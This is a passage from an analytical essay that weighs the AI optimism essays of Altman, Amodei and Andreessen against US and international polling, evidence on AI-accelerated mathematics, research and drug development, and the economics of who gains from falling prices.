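Amodei also has critics who think he worries too much. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said it made him very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. He said he understood the harm delay could do because his father had died of an illness for which doctors found a far better treatment a few years later.

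Mowshowitz, who has long warned about existential risk, was fairly kind to Amodei's 2026 essay. He wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay had "a lot of good bits" for readers who knew the basics but had not thought much about the dangers, and that it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. He thought its main use for people who had followed the subject was to confirm what Amodei already believed.

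## What the public thinks

Critics and admirers have argued over the essays in detail, but most people have probably never seen them. Pollsters have given much better evidence on whether the public shares the essays' outlook than on how readers received them.

### Who read the essays

The best readership figure is for Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, which nearly 600,000 people had read by April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). The article does not explain the count. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about 44% of American adults use ChatGPT. Even if all of Altman's readers were among those users, they would make up only about one in 200 of them.

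Some readers discussed the essay on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025). One thought Altman wrote like an AI that could produce only "platitudes", and another was sad that he had ignored AI companions. A third asked what would become of meaning once machines did people's thinking, while a fourth praised his tact. People who join a company's forum probably like its products more than most, so the amount of criticism is mildly surprising. But we can't tell what other readers thought from the few who chose to comment.

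Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" has stayed in use after news coverage of his essay faded, partly because he keeps repeating it. He used it in a February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, and journalists often quote it when they write about him. Its continued use shows that the phrase is memorable, not that people share his hopes. It works just as well as a warning, and Amodei himself treated the country of geniuses as a national security problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

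### What Americans expect from AI

The longest series of comparable polls comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. It asked 3,488 adults this question in June 2026. All figures in the table are percentages.

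| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 59 |

Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Pew carried out the 2023 survey that summer, before Andreessen published his manifesto, so none of the three essays can have caused the jump. Overall concern has hardly changed since. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the two-point rise since 2025 may be due to chance. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12, from 59% to 47%, among those aged 50 to 64.

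Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, found a different pattern between the same two years. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In 2026, only 9% thought it does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. The two surveys measure different things, since a person can think AI is useful on balance and still feel uneasy about it. In both, young adults' views have worsened the most. In Gallup's, the share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good rose from 30% to 47% in three years.

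Over the same period, Americans became more impressed by what AI can do. Gallup found that the share who think AI is worse than people at driving fell by seven points, and the share who think it is worse at giving medical advice fell by five. Most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as people, not better. So far, goodwill toward AI has not grown much, although a techno-optimist might expect better AI to win the public over.

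People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. About half used chatbots. Roughly six in ten of those users said chatbots helped their productivity, and one in ten said they hurt it, so dissatisfaction with the product is unlikely to be the main reason for the pessimism.

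Americans disagree most clearly with the optimists about jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could imagine "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. Andreessen would reply that cheaper freight creates other jobs, though a 58-year-old driver might not get one.

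The public comes closest to agreeing with the essays when the subject is medicine. In a 2024 Pew survey, 44% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, nearly twice as many as for any of the nine other areas Pew asked about. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that a majority think AI will "alleviate suffering", though three-quarters consider it incapable of making ethical decisions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs.

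Many people who believe AI will bring the promised medical advances do not trust the companies making that promise. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup asked more broadly about businesses that use AI, and only 27% of respondents trusted them at least to some extent. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

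### How fast Americans want AI to develop

Few Americans want AI to develop faster, as Andreessen's manifesto recommends. In the February Pew survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. When the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question in September, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The gap between 2% and 8% may be partly due to the answer options, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure and almost none of AP-NORC's did. In a May poll by the Economist and YouGov, 71% said "too fast" (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

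Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) hold this view. Ortutay and Sanders add that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Poll questions about slowing AI are more informative when they mention a trade-off, because people can otherwise agree without considering one. In a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites this figure in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) but did not conduct the survey. In December, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight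 in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter regulation against the possible loss of the American lead in AI, and a majority chose regulation, reports Swartz (2026), whose firm ran the poll, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Andreessen, by contrast, considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all. About two in three Americans see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

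Answers to polls about AI depend heavily on the alternative offered. A 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 58% chose the advances. That choice did not cover safety rules, so someone who wants AI to cure diseases and cares little about protecting industries could consistently choose the advances and still insist on safety rules.

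In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, 41% of people feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% feared it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it, which is close to what Amodei has advocated since September 2026 and far from accelerationism.

### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States about AI's effects over the next 20 years. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences. The table, based on figures in Stanford HAI's report, shows the percentage of each group that expected a positive effect.

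| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84 | 44 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 |
| School education | 61 | 24 |
| Personal relationships | 22 | 7 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 |

The public expects AI to be used less than experts do, but is more likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's survey, 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with only 39% of experts. Even if experts know better how capable AI will become, that can't explain this gap, because they expect faster progress and wider use. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' forecasts, the public expected slower progress in 71% of the cases where they differed. The typical expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, against 10% for the public.

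Experts do not always forecast better than the public. Stanford HAI notes that the public gave AI a higher chance than experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI solved one in September 2026.

Experts may also be more hopeful about AI because they expect to gain from it. Their skills are in demand, whereas a cashier has no similar reason to welcome automation. People who dislike AI are less likely to work in the field. Pew's comparison cannot separate these effects from the effect of knowing more about AI, and the expert answers are now two years old.

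### Other countries

Americans are unusually wary of AI. In the spring of 2025, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, though it remained lower than in much of Asia. Optimism and anxiety can rise together, as in India, where nervousness grew by 14 points in a year and excitement by two.

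Several things might explain the differences:

- **Economic prospects.** Excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks", according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025). People who have recently seen technology arrive along with higher incomes may expect the same again. This is a correlation, and Ipsos words it cautiously.
- **Who answers the survey.** Online polls in poorer countries reach too many young, urban and educated people. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, who surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, tested part of this explanation. The differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. That makes the gap more credible, but it cannot supply the views of people who are offline.
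- **Experience of AI.** Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* says people in emerging economies use AI more and report more benefits from it. Use may create trust, or trust may encourage use.
- **Trust in government.** Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the Ipsos survey, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. Japan is a problem for this explanation. Only 32% there trust the government on AI, yet Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found trust in AI rising quickly along with its use.

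Morning Consult also found distrust almost only in rich English-speaking countries. The people who can most easily read the three essays in the original English are therefore among those who trust AI least. Shared news media might be one reason, but the pattern alone can't show that.

### Explanations for the distrust

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) links Americans' concern about AI to whether they have used a chatbot, how much they trust science, and whether they prefer precaution or unrestricted innovation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views of AI's usefulness strongly shape whether they see it as a risk or an opportunity.

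More use will not necessarily make the public more favorable, despite these links. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans using ChatGPT rose from 23% in 2024 to 44% in 2026, while concern stayed level. In 2026 Pew reworded its question about use, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Young adults are heavy users and have become more worried. Fear of job losses is a plausible cause, since the share of those under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. However, the fact that both increased over the same period does not prove that one caused the other.

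Many people's confidence in the government to regulate AI apparently depends partly on which party holds the presidency. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%.

Industry leaders disagree about why the public distrusts AI. In 2023, Andreessen blamed a campaign of demoralization. Altman said in April 2026 that fear about AI was justified, and in August Amodei conceded that AI companies had not delivered what they promised. Andreessen's theory does not easily explain why the public accepts the medical benefits of AI more readily than the other benefits. If people had just heard too much bad news, they would probably doubt the cures too. Amodei's explanation fits better, but delivering a cure for cancer would not reassure people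 who mainly fear unemployment.

President Trump has suggested that data centers need "a little public relations help", according to Fortune (2026). Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their area. Better publicity might help if opponents are mistaken about the effects, but not if they correctly expect noise or higher electricity bills.

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the three essays changes readers' views of AI. Researchers would have to give an essay to a random half of a group and a neutral text to the rest, then compare their views afterward, and preferably again some months later. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a related method, showing people pairs of proposed rules that differ in whether their purpose is safety or innovation. This shows which rules people prefer, but not whether a hopeful vision of the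 future would change their minds about AI.

National polls cannot show whether the essays persuaded their readers. Even if all 600,000 readers of *The Gentle Singularity* were American adults and Altman had persuaded them all, Pew's figures would have moved by about 0.2 percentage points, far too little for its survey to detect.

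## Whether AI speeds up science and medicine as forecast

Medicine is the subject on which the public comes closest to agreeing with the essays. It is also where the essays' forecasts can be tested most clearly against events, once their wording is converted into dates.

| Author | Forecast | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days", perhaps longer | June 2027 (1,000 days), March 2030 (2,000) or December 2032 (3,000) |
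| Altman, June 2025 | AI that finds novel insights | 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest |
| Amodei, October 2024 | His whole list of medical advances, if powerful AI comes early | Late 2031 to late 2036 |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" | Before late 2036 |
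| Andreessen, 2023 | Longer lives and far better medicine | No date |

Andreessen set no deadline, which makes his forecast safer than the other two but less useful. Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days", and about 800 had passed by early December 2026. He didn't expect robots until 2027, but his forecast of novel insights in 2026 has come true, most clearly in mathematics.

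### How close AI is to Amodei's definition

Amodei's "powerful AI" is easier to check for than Altman's "superintelligence" because Amodei lists what it can do. It must be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able, for example, to prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels.

AI can now do the first of these. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a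 language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Skilled forecasters had recently given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

The Navier–Stokes work also bears on how long AI can work alone, how fast it works and whether its copies can cooperate. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens. If they shared the work evenly, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, roughly 12 times as fast as a person talks and just inside Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed. People helped by moving agents over from other problems, giving them an earlier result on a simpler equation, and passing the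 best ideas between groups. The 10,000 agents are also far fewer than the millions of copies Amodei envisions, though their number may reflect what OpenAI chose to spend more than what is possible.

Software provides similar evidence that AI can sustain long tasks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Such a translation is easier than writing a difficult program from scratch, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

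AI falls furthest short of Amodei's definition in ordinary office work. The definition requires AI to do anything a remote worker can do, and to do it better than the most capable people. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives that model's score as 41.3%. Despite this improvement, the model still fails most of the projects, and matching a competent freelancer is a lower standard than Amodei's.

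Nobel-level ability across most fields is also unproven. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because it requires no experiments on cells or patients, and a computer can immediately check whether a proof works. Williams suggests that mathematical ability may not carry over to other tasks, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

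Scientists also have to decide what to investigate and how to investigate it, and AI has become very good at deciding how. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. At least two human experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the models were compared with the best attempt. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of their cost. Because there were only eight problems, the true computing ratio could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4.

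In the same test, the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have continued on their earlier, slower trend. AI is therefore getting much quicker at reaching results that experts can also reach, but there is less sign of a sudden jump in the quality of its final results.

AI is weaker at choosing research questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic found a similar weakness in August 2026, when it asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. Neither test involved biology, but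 Amodei's argument depends most on the ability to choose questions well, because he thinks a few brilliant choices of what to pursue drive most of biology's progress.

### AI research on AI

These gaps could close quickly if AI speeds up its own development, as all three authors expect in some form. Altman wrote in June 2025 that scientists were already reporting being two or three times as productive with AI, but he cited no measurements.

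Better evidence arrived in November 2026. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, the evaluation organization METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow that range.

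A small experiment supports the same conclusion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares a newer model with an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

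AI research suits this kind of acceleration because many of its experiments run on computers and finish within hours or days. Doubling its pace brings powerful AI closer, but is little evidence of how much powerful AI could speed up experiments that have to wait months for a mouse to age.

### One slow step

If a share *f* of a project's time cannot be shortened and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the project becomes 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster. For example, if 30% of the time is fixed and the rest of the work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its original time, so it is 2.7 times faster.

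| Share of time that can't be shortened | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A single project can therefore go ten times faster only if no more than a tenth of its time is fixed. Drug development is far from meeting that condition today. Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to an OpenAI policy paper. Suppose discovery and laboratory work take another 4.5 years. If AI did that work ten times faster and the trials stayed the same, a 12-year project would still take almost eight years.

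Laboratory work also has slow steps. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a friendly reply to Amodei, the science writer Niko McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical rather than computational. Most experiments in molecular biology require copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold between 2000 and the mid-2020s, to about 10 cents a letter, but it stopped falling around 2020, and a single human gene still costs several hundred dollars.

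He also thinks biologists understand too little for AI to replace experiments with reasoning. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, without trying it. When researchers deleted an important gene in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have needed to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

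Amodei would answer that his virtual biologist invents faster methods as well as using existing ones. McCarty himself suggests several it might pursue, such as replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in half the time. They disagree mainly about what comes first. McCarty wants to start with better tools and data, because AI needs them to learn how cells work, while Amodei expects AI to build the tools.

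Some early results support both of them. AI models designed experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and, after six rounds, beat the previous best method of making proteins outside cells by 40%. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* attributes the gain more to running experiments around the clock than to superior intelligence. The result is encouraging for AI in biology, but it also means that the number of experiments had been limiting progress, much as McCarty had argued.

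### Many projects at once

Amodei argues that AI can compensate for fixed delays by running many projects in parallel. If ten times as many drugs enter development each year, ten times as many come out, even if each one takes as long as before.

This is a good answer to the calculation above, which applies to one project and not to a whole field. But the first cures still arrive only after the full delay, and eight years is most of a forecast that covers just five to ten. Some projects also need the results of earlier ones, as Amodei himself says. If AI takes three years to invent a new way of measuring what goes wrong in Alzheimer's, the drugs that depend on it start three years late, however many laboratories are waiting.

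The third weakness is that trials compete for the same scarce resources, above all patients. Unger and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial. Ten times as many trials of the same size would need about 70%.

Amodei expects better drugs to need smaller trials, which is statistically sound. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. To run ten times as many trials with the same total number of patients, the average drug would have to work about 3.2 times as well as today's. That would be a large improvement in the average, though a few real cures would far exceed it. Parallel work therefore helps much more if AI finds far better drugs than if it finds many more drugs like today's.

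### What economists say about weak links

Economists have a general version of this argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the production of anything, including new ideas, as requiring many tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another. The slowest tasks are "weak links" that hold back total output. How strongly they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is one half, the resources for each task stay the same, and 70% of tasks become ten times as productive while the other 30% do not improve, output rises to 2.7 times its original level. The arithmetic is the same as in the table above.

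The idea has some historical support. An ordinary desk computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, according to a summary of Jones's work on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). Jones and Tonetti calculate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had kept improving machines at the tasks they already did but had never automated another task.

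Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth then accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, still a generation later than the decade Amodei forecasts.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to these weak links. The simulations base their pace of automation on the past, when no machine could design its own experiments, and a machine that could do every task would leave no weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another growth model in which bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough. The economists have therefore shown that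 automating most of research is not enough and that the largest gains come only with the last slow tasks, but they have not shown that Amodei is wrong. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of what people still have to do, which is close to what the newest models do worst.

Medicine may also do better than the economy as a whole. People could live much longer without GDP growing much faster, and Conversable Economist suggests that health gains may matter more than faster growth.

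### What medical trials have found

The best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, AI scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other group, without causing more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

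The most important result for the women was the number of cancers found between screenings, because these tend to be more dangerous. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can find more cancers with less work, but it does not yet show that AI saves lives.

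The study also shows how long it takes to test a new medical tool. The researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and published the main result in January 2026, because they had to wait two years to see who developed cancer. By then the software they had tested was several generations out of date. It was also a narrow tool for reading scans, unlike the general AI in the essays and closer to what Tegmark and Gebru would prefer companies to build.

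Drugs are closer to what Amodei has in mind. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 milliliters in the 17 on the placebo.

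That is promising, since existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were so small that the true gain on the highest dose could have been anywhere from 11 to 186 milliliters, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Insilico went from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, which usually takes three or four years. But the trials took the normal time, and the company had results from 71 patients about six years after it started.

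Other drugs have had mixed results. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on how much the simulations contributed to its design. Earlier that year Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its leading candidate for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer-term results failed to confirm an early sign of benefit.

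Single drugs prove little either way, so success rates are more useful. New drugs go through three phases of trials: the first mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third confirms the benefit in many more patients. The table compares all drugs between 2011 and 2020, from a report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), with AI-discovered drugs up to 2023, from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*

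| | All drugs | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Passed phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |

AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can safely take. If nothing else changed, this would raise the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market from about 8% to 13%. But most drugs fail in phase 2, usually because the idea about the disease was wrong. The evidence for AI in phase 2 is very thin, since four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between 12% and 74%.

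### What 2030 could show

Amodei's medical forecast has no fixed end date because its ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. In June 2026 he estimated that this would probably happen between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the ten years would end in 2037 or 2038. If trials keep taking as long as they do now, a drug would have to enter them by 2030 or very soon after to arrive in time. Few of the cures would be on sale by then, but a tenfold acceleration should already be visible in the earlier stages of drug development.

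| Measure | Recent level | Would support the forecast by 2030 | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New techniques as important as CRISPR | About one a year, by Amodei's estimate | Five or more a year, with many laboratories using them | Still about one a year |
| Phase 2 success of AI-discovered drugs | 4 of 10 | At least 60% over 50 or more trials | About 30%, as for other drugs |
| Length of clinical trials | Nearly 7.5 years | Under four years for the most effective drugs | No change |
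| Replacing slow tests | Animal and human studies for nearly every drug | Regulators accept simulations in place of some of them | Simulations still mispredict what happens in people |

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but phase 2 deserves the most weight. American regulators approve around 50 new drugs a year. If 8% of candidates succeed, approving 500 a year would require more than 6,000 to enter trials annually, too many for the available patients and doctors. At a 40% success rate, 1,250 would be enough.

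Cancer death rates in 2030 will be a poor test of Amodei's forecast. A 95% fall in ten years would require an average drop of about 26% a year, compared with about 2% now. But if the cures came late in the decade, as Amodei's own list of delays implies, the rate in 2030 would still be declining slowly. That would not refute his forecast, though it would make "less than a decade" look very ambitious.

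Altman's forecast of superintelligence is easier to judge. For it to come true by March 2030, 2,000 days after his essay, an AI would have to complete nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's projects and choose research questions better than leading scientists do. If AI could do neither by the end of 2032, "a few thousand days" would be wrong in its most natural sense, despite his caveat that it might take longer. Andreessen said in spring 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but in December AI still did not meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Good results in medicine would support Andreessen's optimism as much as Amodei's, but because Andreessen gave no date, no result in 2030 could count against his.

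Amodei can also defend his forecast by saying that powerful AI has not arrived yet. If no model has met his definition by 2030, the compressed 21st century will remain untested, but his prediction of when it would begin will have failed.

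## Whether prices fall and who gains

Faster discovery makes people better off only if they can afford the results. Andreessen, Altman and Amodei all expect AI to make many things cheaper, but lower prices are little help to someone whose income has fallen more than prices have. Who gains therefore depends on wages and ownership as well as prices.

### What Nordhaus measured

Andreessen puts the ratio of public to private gain from innovation at 50 to 1. He takes the figure from William Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are what a company earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital.

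Nordhaus estimated these profits for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He worked backward from economy-wide figures for productivity, prices and profits rather than following individual inventions. He concluded that innovators at first keep about 7% of the value they create, and judged that they then lose about a fifth of that advantage each year as rivals catch up. Over an innovation's whole life, they keep about 2.2% of the value.

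Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year. The innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. After 16 years it has earned about $34, or 2% of the $1,600 society has saved. Nordhaus gives later years less weight instead of stopping after a set number of years, but the effect is similar.

The result is an average over half a century of innovations, many of which rivals could copy easily. AI companies might keep a larger share. If an innovator kept 20% at first and lost only a tenth of its advantage each year, it would collect about 10% over the same 16 years.

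The estimate also doesn't show how everyone else shares the remaining 98%. Most of it reaches people as lower prices, so the biggest spenders save the most. If all prices fall by a tenth, a household that spends $200,000 a year saves $20,000 and one that spends $20,000 saves $2,000. Someone who loses a job to the innovation may lose far more than they save from lower prices.

Even if Andreessen's ratio is right and innovators keep only a small share of the value they create, wealth could still become more concentrated than ever. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth reached about 2% of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. He can imagine AI and chip companies worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions.

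### The price of AI and the price of building it

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least as fast as Altman says. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the cheapest model matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of about 19-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

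The best results can still be expensive, because newer models cost more and people let them work longer. At $10 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens used for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would cost $1.3 million. Ordinary AI could become almost free while the most capable systems remain mostly a tool for large organizations.

Building AI has also made some other goods more expensive. Data centers and phones both need memory chips. The market research firm IDC forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise by about 29% (Android Authority, December 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). It expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Andreessen cites the smartphone as one example of a product that is the same for rich and poor.

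His theory of markets suggests that the shortage will pass, since high prices give chip makers a reason to expand. The memory market has swung between shortage and glut before. But factories take years to build, and IDC expects phone shipments to fall again in 2027. If demand from data centers keeps growing as fast as supply, the usual glut may not follow.

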